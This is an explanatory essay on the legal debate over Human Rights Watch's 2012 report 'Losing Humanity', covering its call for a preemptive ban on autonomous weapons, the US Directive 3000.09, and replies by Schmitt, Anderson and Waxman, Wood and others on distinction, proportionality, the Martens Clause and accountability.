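# The Legal Debate over "Losing Humanity", the 2012 Report against Autonomous Weapons

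## What "Losing Humanity" claimed and the law it relied on

*Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* is a 50-page report about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation based in New York, wrote it with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School ("the clinic") and released it on 19 November 2012. The report, which called them "fully autonomous weapons", accepted that no army had one yet but cited predictions that armies could have them within 20 to 30 years. It urged governments to ban them before then, which lawyers call a preemptive ban.

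Human Rights Watch (2014) described "Losing Humanity" as the first major civil society report on autonomous weapons. Lawyers responded within months, and much of their debate since has been about two questions already in the report: whether a machine could ever follow the law of war, and what states should do while that remains unknown.

"Losing Humanity" called on all states to prohibit the development, production and use of autonomous weapons through a binding treaty and national laws. It also asked states to review the relevant technologies and components from the start of development through testing. It asked roboticists to establish a professional code of conduct that would bring legal and ethical concerns into every stage of their work.

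Including "development" makes this list ambitious, because a treaty that banned only use would let a state build and store the weapon and decide later whether to use it. "Losing Humanity" sought to stop the work before armies had spent money on the weapon and built doctrine around it, on the theory that few governments give up a weapon they have already paid for.

### In, on and out of the loop

"Losing Humanity" sorted robotic weapons by a person's role in the "loop", military writers' term for the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the robot uses force only on a human command, as when the remote pilot of an armed drone pulls the trigger. With a human on the loop, the robot selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot selects targets and fires without any human input.

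The proposed ban covers out-of-the-loop weapons and also on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. For example, the US Navy's Phalanx, a defensive gun that "Losing Humanity" discussed as a forerunner of autonomous weapons, fires at incoming missiles within seconds. An operator with a second or two to veto a shot can rely on little except the machine's own assessment of the situation. If nominal supervision were enough to escape the treaty, a state could keep using such weapons by putting someone in front of a screen.

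"Losing Humanity" offered no measure of how much supervision is enough, so a government lawyer could not tell from its definition alone which existing defensive systems the ban would cover. By May 2014 Human Rights Watch and the clinic were writing of weapons that fire "without meaningful human involvement", which left the same uncertainty about what counts as "meaningful".

### The rules of war

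International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it, regardless of who started it. Its main treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977, and many of its rules also bind states as custom. Custom matters here because the United States never ratified Protocol I, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law.

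Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former. When armies wear uniforms, soldiers can do this largely by appearance. In an insurgency, fighters dress like everyone else, and civilians lose protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so a soldier has to judge people by their conduct and often by their intentions.

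In the best-known example from "Losing Humanity", two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise her fear and their game, and would hold fire. A robot might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals, and might attack. The example is invented, and "Losing Humanity" supports it with the views of philosophers and roboticists, not with trials of any recognition system. But it correctly identifies a difficulty that better cameras would not solve, because the soldier needs to know what these people mean to do.

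Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The two have no common measure, so lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. "Losing Humanity" gives the example of an enemy leader in a city street that a school bus may enter. Whoever decides on the strike has to judge how much the leader's death would help the campaign, how likely the bus is to appear, and what loss of life would make the strike excessive, and each of those judgements can change within a minute. According to the report, it is highly unlikely that programmers could prepare a robot in advance for the endless variety of such situations.

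"Losing Humanity" also relied on military necessity, the principle that an armed force may use only the force it needs to achieve a legitimate military aim, and only within the other rules of war. Its example was an enemy soldier who has been hit and is lying on the ground. The soldier may be stunned, faking, slightly wounded or unable to fight, and a robot that cannot tell which might shoot again unnecessarily. The report also warned that governments might one day cite military necessity to justify using the robots at all, arguing that only a machine could react fast enough to an enemy's machines.

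The law also requires precautions in attack, a rule that mattered more in the replies than in the report. Attackers must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including choosing the least harmful weapon that will achieve the aim.

The Martens Clause applies where no treaty covers a case, and leaves people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and states repeated it in Protocol I. "Losing Humanity" suggested that many people find the idea of a machine deciding to kill repugnant, and that this reaction could itself count against autonomous weapons in law.

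Article 36 of Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. "Losing Humanity" emphasizes the word "studies" because it supports the report's demand that reviews begin early, before a half-autonomous prototype has funding and supporters.

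### Claims beyond the law of war

The report's other arguments depend less on these rules. "Losing Humanity" argued that because robots lack compassion, using them would remove a check that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians, even when a dictator orders it. It also said that leaders who could fight without risking their own troops would find it easier to start wars, and that civilians would suffer more of the harm. Finally, it claimed that no court could fairly hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing by such a weapon, whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that this gap "would weaken the law's power to deter future violations".

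The claim about starting wars is about politicians, so it would stand even if a robot followed every rule perfectly. The claim about responsibility depends partly on each country's law, which legislators can change.

### How sure were the authors?

Critics soon noticed that "Losing Humanity" makes its central legal claim with varying degrees of certainty. Its summary states that robots with complete autonomy "would be incapable" of meeting the standards of international humanitarian law. Chapter IV, which sets out the legal argument, opens with an "initial evaluation" that such robots "would appear" incapable of meeting them. The next sentence states without qualification that the robots would fail to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, but says only that they "might" contravene the Martens Clause. Human Rights Watch made the strongest claim in its announcement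 of the report, which described weapons that "would inherently lack" the human qualities behind these checks.

If autonomous weapons are by nature incapable of obeying the law, they are unlawful per se, meaning illegal whatever the target, and a treaty would mostly write down existing law. If they only appear incapable on the evidence of 2012, the claim is a forecast about engineering, and states have to decide how far to act on it. A preemptive ban is defensible on a forecast, given how bad the outcome could be and how hard it is to withdraw a weapon once armies have it. But that is an argument from caution, and it needs different support from an argument that the weapons are already illegal. "Losing Humanity" moved between the two arguments, which left the weaker parts of the stronger claim open to attack.

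### Directive 3000.09

On 21 November 2012, two days after the report came out, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive amounts to a rival answer, though it was signed too soon to be a reply. It lets the military keep the option of autonomous weapons and control them through its own procedures.

The Pentagon's definition is close to the report's but broader. In the current wording, quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Pentagon includes supervised weapons even if the operator can override them, whereas "Losing Humanity" included on-the-loop weapons only when the supervision was nominal.

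The Pentagon treated the category quite differently. It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this standard has never had a clear definition. The standard does not obviously require a person to approve each target. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target before launching the weapon may have exercised enough judgment.

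Under the 2012 version of the Defense Department's policy, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials had to approve it again before troops received it. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack. Outsiders and even officers have often mistaken this review requirement for a ban. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an army colonel in charge of counter-drone technology who believed the policy forbade autonomy in uses it actually exempted from senior review.

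The Department of Defense replaced its directive on autonomy in weapon systems on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to run the reviews, but no major new limits. Garamone (2023) reported in the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core "remains unchanged". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed, and for that reason called the new directive an "inadequate response" to the legal and ethical risks.

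The U.S. Department of Defense requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. This places a duty on identifiable people, which partly meets the report's complaint about accountability. The requirement does not specify what happens when everyone took appropriate care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how strictly the department applies the senior review. DefenseScoop spent months in 2023 asking the department how the reviews were going and learned little.

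A directive is internal policy, and the executive can rewrite it at will. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

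The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the standard of appropriate human judgement. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy this definition. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July 2026. The 90-day period ended on 3 September, apparently without a public announcement of a new text.

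On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement standard and the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would need a way to intervene in or stop an attack, weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Otherwise it largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and it leaves much of the checking to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

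### Replies and counter-replies

The argument over *Losing Humanity* took place partly in law journals and partly in United Nations meetings. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records the early steps at the UN.

- February 2013: Michael Schmitt, of the US Naval War College, publishes his argument that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves.
- April 2013: campaigners launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinates, and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman publish their case for regulation instead of a ban.
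- May 2013: Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, calls for national moratoria.
- July 2013: the roboticist Ronald Arkin restates his argument that robots could spare more civilians than soldiers do.
- November 2013: 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, agree to hold a meeting of experts the following May.
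- May 2014: Human Rights Watch and the clinic answer the main arguments against a ban in time for that meeting.
- April 2015: the two organisations return to accountability in *Mind the Gap*.
- December 2016: they take their critics' objections one at a time in *Making the Case*.
- August 2018: they rebuild the legal argument around the Martens Clause in *Heed the Call*.

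## Schmitt's argument that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argued that "Losing Humanity" merged the question of whether a weapon is unlawful per se with the question of whether somebody has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. A rifle is a lawful weapon, though a soldier who shoots a civilian with it breaks the law. A biological weapon is unlawful even if it infects only enemy troops. On this view, "Losing Humanity" showed at most that armies could misuse autonomous weapons.

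Schmitt had previously argued with Human Rights Watch about the 2003 war in Iraq. He called its reports deservedly influential. He took literally its claim that no autonomous weapon could obey the law of war, and most of his article examines whether customary law already forbids all such weapons.

### Three tests for the weapon itself

A weapon that no treaty prohibits by name is unlawful in itself only if it causes unnecessary suffering, if nobody can direct it at a military target, or if nobody can control its effects. Schmitt argued that autonomy entails none of these.

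The rule against unnecessary suffering protects combatants, and it concerns the injury a weapon inflicts, not how the weapon finds its target. An autonomous aircraft armed with bombs whose fragments surgeons cannot easily locate in a wound would be unlawful because of the bombs, not its autonomy.

His example for the rule on aiming was the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq used in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missile itself was lawful because it could strike troops in open desert, or a very large base, without much danger to civilians. Iraq also launched Scuds towards cities, where they could not reliably hit any particular military target, and those launches were plainly unlawful.

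Schmitt reasoned in the same way about an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all. An army could lawfully use it against a tank formation in remote desert, where there are no civilians to mistake for soldiers, but not along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. One realistic lawful use is enough to keep the weapon from being unlawful per se.

The standard example of a weapon with uncontrollable effects is a disease that spreads beyond the soldiers it first infects. An autonomous system could fail this test too, for instance by attacking a shared computer network with malware likely to spread to civilian machines and do physical damage. Here too, the system would be unlawful because of the malware rather than its autonomy.

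Schmitt accepted that an autonomous weapon could be unlawful per se, depending on its intended use. An anti-personnel system built for cities, where civilians and fighters are both regularly present, is unlawful per se if it cannot tell them apart. If a state intends a system without that ability for empty places, the system must have some means of staying in them, such as a short range, a programmed boundary or a time limit.

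Both sides agree that a robot unable to tell a child with a toy gun from a fighter cannot lawfully be used in a city. They disagree about robots meant for other places. A government could get such a robot through an Article 36 review as a desert weapon, then send it into a city five years later. That would be unlawful, but the review would not have prevented it, because reviewers consider a weapon's normal, expected use. Schmitt also held that they should generally leave out proportionality, since it depends on circumstances.

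Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic answered Schmitt in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), which took on 12 arguments against a ban, many of them in his own words. The paper came out the week of a UN meeting on the weapons in Geneva, which drew more than 400 delegates, according to the clinic. *Making the Case* (2016), also from Human Rights Watch, extended the list to 16 arguments.

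Neither paper shows that the desert attack on tanks would be illegal, but both reply that one can invent a lawful use for almost any weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, used to say that an army could fire them at a lone military target in an unpopulated desert. But armies used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2016.

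This is persuasive as a prediction about armies, but it doesn't address Schmitt's argument. Firing a cluster munition into a town, like firing a Scud at a city, is an unlawful use of a weapon that also has lawful uses. The record in Iraq and Lebanon gives states a reason to give up such a weapon, but it doesn't refute his reading of existing law.

### Putting the rules into software

People who use a lawful weapon must still obey the rules in each attack. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a combatant must presume that the person is a civilian. This presumption applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate.

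Schmitt admitted that software that measures doubt would be highly challenging to write, but thought it possible in theory. The system would use its sensor readings to estimate how likely a person is to be a lawful target. Evidence that the person is a child would lower the estimate substantially, and evidence of carrying a weapon or launching a missile would raise it. Human operators would set the amount of doubt at which the system must hold fire, and could tolerate more on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. If they tolerated an unreasonable amount, their attacks would be indiscriminate.

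Human Rights Watch and the clinic doubted that any such score could replace a person's reading of another person. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, can depend on tone of voice, facial expression and body language. They argued that humans can identify with other humans, whereas programmers must prepare a machine in advance. That last point applies more to hand-written rules than to today's systems, which learn from examples and can respond to situations no programmer listed. But learning does not guarantee accuracy, and neither side in this exchange cited an error rate for any real recognition system.

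US forces already use software for part of the proportionality assessment, in a procedure called collateral damage estimation. Planners estimate the likely civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the chance that people are in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the strike. That officer weighs the expected casualties against the military advantage. Schmitt thought an autonomous weapon could usually estimate civilian casualties about as reliably as the existing procedure.

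Military advantage is harder to assess, because it depends on the state of the war. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front. A command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of this kind in the near future.

His solution was to have a person make the assessment beforehand. The operators would decide how many civilian casualties are generally proportionate to destroying one tank, and set that number as the weapon's ceiling. He left the number open, so suppose that it is two. The weapon finds a lone tank beside a farmhouse, estimates three civilian casualties and holds fire. Later it makes the same estimate for a tank that belongs to a concentration of tanks, which is a greater threat. The operators have programmed the ceiling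 to rise to four in that case, so the weapon attacks. They could also set a higher ceiling for tanks heading towards the front than for tanks heading away.

In this scheme, people decide in advance how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a tank, and the machine compares its estimate with that ceiling. Because people set the ceiling without seeing the particular tank, Schmitt said that it must start very conservative and that operators must be able to adjust it as the military situation changes. He did not expect software to foresee everything, but noted that soldiers do not either, and that the law requires only that both be reasonable.

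Both sides quoted the same sentence from the Red Cross commentary on Protocol I, which calls proportionality a question of "common sense and good faith" for commanders. Schmitt took it to mean that the law gives commanders wide discretion, which can include setting a ceiling in advance. Human Rights Watch and the clinic thought it showed that the judgement requires qualities no machine has.

### When does the attacker decide?

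This dispute stems from a disagreement about when proportionality must be judged. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that whether an attack is proportionate depends on conditions at the moment of the strike. In their view, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon hours earlier has to rely on the manufacturer's predictions of how it will behave. They also argued that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack, and that no human exercises judgement when the weapon fires.

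*Out of the Loop* (2013), a longer version of Schmitt's argument written with Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, had already taken the opposite view. It argued that people would still make the subjective decisions, and could lawfully make them earlier than they do now. Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale Law School, illustrated this position in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015) with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. The commander who launches it does not know which radars it will hit, but does know that it will attack only radars that fit its settings, within a certain area and for a limited time. The commander can therefore judge in advance whether any of those attacks would be excessive.

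Judging in advance can work for the Harpy, because its targets are distinctive and its mission is short. Crootof added that commanders should generally not authorise such weapons for long-range unsupervised missions or in unknown territory, which conceded much of what worried the clinic. The law also obliges attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. A great deal more can change after launch when a weapon searches for days rather than minutes, so somebody has to be in a position to notice and call off the attack.

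Brenneke (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, reached the clinic's conclusion from premises close to Schmitt's. He found that software can already calculate expected collateral damage and that distinction is the most promising area for research. But he considered military advantage too complex and subjective for machines to judge, and concluded that the weapons would be incompatible with the law for the foreseeable future. Schmitt agreed that machines could not make this judgment but, unlike Brenneke, thought a person could make it beforehand. Brenneke's remedy is milder than a full ban, since he would accept weapons with a human on the loop.

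### Precautions in attack

Schmitt found it hard to explain why "Losing Humanity" did not examine precautions in attack, which he considered central to judging the use of any weapon. These precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. For example, if commanders could spare a surveillance drone to narrow down the enemy's location, they could not lawfully send in an autonomous weapon without using the drone first.

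For Schmitt, the key requirement was the duty to choose the least harmful weapon that will achieve the aim. If human-controlled weapons do less harm, this rule already obliges armies to prefer them. He also used the rule to argue against a ban. In some attacks an autonomous weapon might be less harmful, perhaps because it has better sensors or carries non-lethal arms. A ban would then leave the army free to use the more harmful human-controlled weapon, provided the attack was still proportionate.

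Human Rights Watch and the clinic answered that this safeguard works only if armies obey it, and that some care little for the law while others might break it in desperate circumstances. Every rule of war, including a ban, has this limitation, although a ban on production would at least leave fewer of the weapons available.

A better objection is that the rule requires the human-controlled weapon only when using it is "feasible". By Schmitt's account, the army need not choose that weapon if it is less likely to succeed or would put its operator at significant risk. Schmitt and Thurnher listed the reasons armies will want autonomy: remotely piloted aircraft need large crews (at least 55 people for one Predator drone, by some estimates), enemies can jam their communications, and human operators may be too slow. A commander could cite any of these reasons to call the human-controlled weapon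 impractical, and the rule would then not require it in the wars for which armies want autonomous weapons.

### The Martens Clause

Schmitt read the Martens Clause only as a way to fill gaps in the law, and thought few gaps were left. Since 1899 states have written many weapons treaties, including those on incendiary weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and customary law has grown. He considered it exceptionally unlikely that a new weapon would comply with all this law yet be unlawful under the clause alone.

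Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that those treaties would govern what an autonomous weapon carries but have no rules about autonomy. Four years later, Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) made the case more fully. It argued that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined a robot that decides for itself when to use force, and that the rules of distinction and proportionality cover such a robot only in general terms. It quoted the US tribunal at Nuremberg, which said in 1948 that the Martens Clause applies when "specific provisions" do not cover a case.

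Whether the clause applies therefore depends on what "covered" means. If general rules are enough, it hardly ever applies, because the rule of distinction binds the users of every weapon, including weapons not yet invented. If only rules about a specific weapon count, the clause applies to every new kind of weapon until states write a treaty about it. The Nuremberg wording supports the clinic's reading, but it does not settle what effect the clause has when it applies.

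Human Rights Watch and the clinic set out three views of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest, the clause is a reminder that custom still binds states on matters that treaties don't cover, as Britain argued before the International Court of Justice in the 1996 nuclear weapons case. The clinic objected that this makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. On the broadest view, those words are independent standards, and a weapon that violates either is unlawful in itself. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using them to interpret other rules in cases of doubt. Only the broadest view would make autonomous weapons illegal today. The clinic did not insist on that view, but argued that states must at least take both standards into account.

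Under the heading of humanity, Human Rights Watch and the clinic again cited robots' lack of compassion. They also argued that even a robot that adequately protected human life would fail to respect the dignity of the people it killed, because it could not understand what a death means. Better sensors would not weaken this argument, so it is stronger than the forecasts about distinction. But it persuades only people who think that dignity depends on who or what decides to kill.

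The evidence on public conscience was thinner. Human Rights Watch reported that in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 68 percent of those with a view opposed the weapons, as did 73 percent of active-duty military personnel. In 2016 it cited a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56 percent were opposed. By July 2018, 26 states supported a preemptive ban. These figures can help a campaign for a treaty, but a modest majority in a poll and the support of a minority of governments do not show that public conscience already forbids the weapons.

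### Wood's defence of 2025

In December 2025 the *Texas National Security Review* published *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a new version of Schmitt's argument by Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology. Wood (2025) credits Schmitt with an early form of the argument. He says that critics were then careful for a while to distinguish weapons from their uses, but later went back to confusing the two, and he cites "Making the Case" as one example of this confusion.

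Wood goes further than Schmitt and argues that the law can oblige an army to use an autonomous weapon. In Wood's example, an enemy command centre in a city holds many soldiers and between five and ten civilians, and is valuable enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision bomb that will kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone will kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Since the drone kills fewer civilians, Wood concludes that the duty to take precautions in attack rules out the bomb.

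The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner by accident, while the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood answers that a machine cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, because it only carries out a process that a person started. The person aims both weapons at the command centre, and in both cases the civilian deaths are foreseen side effects.

This is persuasive for the command centre because the whole building is a lawful target and the attacker could have destroyed all of it. If the same drone were searching a neighbourhood for armed men, the cleaner's death would not be incidental to an attack on any single target, and the attacker would have released a weapon known to shoot people holding mops.

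Wood also argues that machines can recognise surrender, because soldiers must show it clearly and some existing systems already detect raised hands or a white flag. Where fighters wear no uniform and look like civilians, he says the weapon should hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting, for example by pointing a gun at friendly troops. A program this cautious would spare some real fighters, such as lookouts. But it would treat a child who points a toy gun at a soldier as a fighter, so the best-known example in "Losing Humanity" still counts against this test.

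Apparently no one has yet published a legal reply to Wood's article. Brenneke's view from 2018 is the closest thing to one, but it is more about proportionality than distinction, Wood's strongest subject.

### Lawful weapons and treaties

Schmitt's argument defeats the claim that existing law already forbids autonomous weapons as a class. Schmitt and Thurnher said that some designs would be unlawful per se, but autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. By 2014, Human Rights Watch and the clinic had softened their claim, writing that the weapons would "likely" never comply reliably. Daniele Amoroso, an Italian international lawyer, finds most of the campaign's concerns well founded. But in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons* (2017), he complained that its supporters tended to reaffirm their position instead of answering their critics' arguments, and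 gave the 2016 paper as an example.

Schmitt also concluded that a ban was insupportable "as a matter of law", but this does not follow from his argument. States can prohibit a weapon without first finding it unlawful in itself. They banned antipersonnel mines by treaty in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though armies could use both lawfully in places without civilians. The governments that joined gave up those lawful uses because the other uses had killed so many people. A treaty can also forbid developing and producing a weapon, activities that the general law of war mostly does not regulate.

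The United States has joined neither treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher attributed this partly to campaigns that strayed from the law and from military realities, and they feared this would happen again. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind countries that stayed out of it, but Human Rights Watch and the clinic expected the resulting stigma to restrain many of them anyway.

The comparison with mines and cluster munitions is also weak for the clinic's purposes, because campaigners against those weapons could point to years of civilian casualties, whereas a preemptive ban has to rely on a forecast. The closest precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch noted that states adopted it without agreeing that the lasers were already unlawful. Schmitt thought that ban had deprived armies of very little, because lasers that blind people temporarily can generally do the same job.

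## Anderson and Waxman's case for regulation instead of a ban

In April 2013 the American law professors Anderson and Waxman argued against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford. They agreed with Schmitt that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. States can still ban a weapon that existing law permits, and most of the paper is about whether they should do so as a matter of policy. Anderson and Waxman thought a treaty banning the weapons would fail, that it would do harm if it succeeded, and that governments had a better way to control them.

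### One small step at a time

Anderson and Waxman expected armies to reach autonomy gradually. They imagined a small armed robot scouting ahead of infantry in a town. In the first version, the robot looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next, the robot begins the attack itself and the soldier can only veto it. A later version selects targets and fires on its own, and requests a soldier's approval only when it calculates that civilian harm would exceed a set level. Each change is modest and has a military reason. For example, enemies can jam or hack the link between soldier and robot, which gives the army a reason to build a robot that works without it.

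A treaty banning autonomous weapons would have to state which robots are illegal. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), which Anderson and Waxman wrote with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, argues that armies could easily evade such a ban and that other states would struggle to enforce it. A robot with a human veto uses basically the same technology as one without, so an army could remove the veto by reprogramming the robot. Whether the veto means anything also depends on the operator's training, the time available and the conditions of the battle, which an inspector could not judge by examining only the robot.

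"Losing Humanity" had recognized part of this problem, so its proposed ban also covered weapons with only nominal supervision. Anderson and Waxman also listed the mistaken belief that an operator can meaningfully supervise a weapon in real time among the technology's real dangers.

Anderson and Waxman's argument that compliance with a ban would be hard to check is stronger than their argument about definitions. Laws often draw a line across a continuum, as speed limits do, and the Pentagon's directive requires officials to decide which weapons are autonomous enough to need senior review. But those officials know how their operators train and how commanders plan to use the weapon, which a foreign government trying to verify a treaty would not know.

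### What a treaty would cost

Anderson and Waxman thought that even with an agreed definition, a ban would have little appeal for the states most likely to build the weapons. States that did join might cheat, and cheating would be hard to detect because much of the underlying technology is civilian.

Anderson and Waxman were particularly worried about crude weapons. They thought someone, "maybe in China, maybe in Russia", would probably build and sell a robot for city fighting that shoots at whoever is firing a gun and ignores nearby civilians. Such a robot is much easier to make than one that complies with the law. The United States and its allies would not use it, but they might have to fight it and might need autonomous defences to react in time. A ban that only the more scrupulous states observed could leave them without those defences.

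Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that earlier bans have a mixed record. Prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded, leaving rules about how to use them. The ban on poison gas has held up well, and they noted that many people consider the 1997 landmine treaty a success, though they called it an exception. They attributed this record to armies' tendency to adopt any weapon that gives a large advantage. If autonomy is as valuable in fast combat as they believed, it will be harder to ban than landmines were.

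Their last objection was that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Autonomous weapons might eventually identify targets better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do, or use less force. If a treaty also forbade development, nobody would find out whether they could. Anderson and Waxman wrote that supporters of a ban must take responsibility for the risk to civilians.

Anderson and Waxman acknowledged in 2013 that this benefit was only a possibility. They considered it "quite possible" that the weapons would never meet the legal standard, but objected that "Losing Humanity" was too confident they never would. This uncertainty is a good reason to allow research but a weaker reason to allow deployment, since an army could field the weapons long before anyone knew whether they protected civilians.

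### National reviews and hard rules

Anderson and Waxman also argued that governments should not wait and see, because engineers were already making design choices that would be difficult to reverse. Once a state had spent heavily on a design, its lawyers might justify the weapon instead of examining it. "Losing Humanity" had given much the same reason for starting reviews early.

Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to begin legal review during research and development, and to test each system to find out where it could lawfully operate. A weapon might be found unlawful for use in a city but lawful against submarines. The government would publish the principles it applied and periodically explain its decisions. It would keep test results from its enemies but share them with allies to work out common standards. A group of experts might write guidance for everyone, as one did for cyber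 warfare in the *Tallinn Manual*, which does not bind states. Later the standards could become the basis for export controls. Their 2014 paper with Reisner proposed a "three-tiered process" for regulating the development, deployment and use of the weapons.

Anderson and Waxman proposed that the first generation of autonomous weapons avoid the hardest legal judgements by following a fixed rule instead of weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. For example, a weapon would hold fire or ask an operator whenever it detects a person within a set distance of the target. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) gave a similar rule, under which the weapon does not fire if it detects any civilians.

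A machine can apply the first rule just by detecting people, which is much easier than deciding who is a civilian. The second rule requires it to distinguish civilians from combatants, unless it treats everyone it detects as a civilian. Strict rules also exclude many of the targets armies want to attack. A tank normally has a crew, so a weapon that held fire near any person could not attack it without an operator's approval or an exception for crews. These rules suit missile defence and attacks on unmanned machines, where autonomy was already least controversial.

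The plan's larger weakness is that it relies on governments to restrain themselves and to disclose how they do so. Anderson and Waxman admitted that defence officials would naturally prefer to reveal nothing, and urged the United States to be as open as possible about its procedures, even if not about its results. The Pentagon has published its policy since 2012, but outsiders have learned little about its senior reviews, the part of the system this argument depends on most.

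### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

"Losing Humanity" concluded that no court could fairly hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. Schmitt answered that a person who programs an autonomous weapon to commit war crimes, or who launches it unlawfully, is liable for the result.

That covers the clearest cases. If a commander sends a weapon into a crowded market knowing that it cannot recognise civilians, a court can judge that decision like any other. But the same reasoning does not cover a weapon that kills a family even though it passed its review and was deployed where its designers intended.

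By 2017 Anderson and Waxman were describing this difficulty almost as forcefully as the report had. In their account, there might be nobody to hold accountable, because the soldier cannot be expected to understand the programming, the law judges designers by the standards of product liability, which covers defective goods and not war crimes, and the planners could not know exactly how the machine would behave in battle.

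Anderson and Waxman replied that prosecuting individuals is only one way to enforce the law of war, and not the main one. They put more weight on the responsibility of the state or other armed party doing the fighting. A state affects how its forces behave through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews, and other states can put pressure on it when it breaks the law. They thought that if autonomous weapons reduced the harm done in war, it would be wrong to give up that benefit to ensure there was always a person to blame.

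They also suggested in 2013 that software might make some decisions easier to examine, because programmers would have to write down value judgements that soldiers keep in their heads. This is less convincing given what Anderson and colleagues conceded in 2014, that people may be unable to predict what a complex system will do or work out afterwards why it did it. If a system learns from examples, its programmers may never have written the relevant judgement into the code. Anderson and colleagues answered that soldiers already use equipment whose workings they do not understand, and need only know its general abilities and limits. That knowledge is enough to use a weapon responsibly, but it may not help an investigator explain a particular death.

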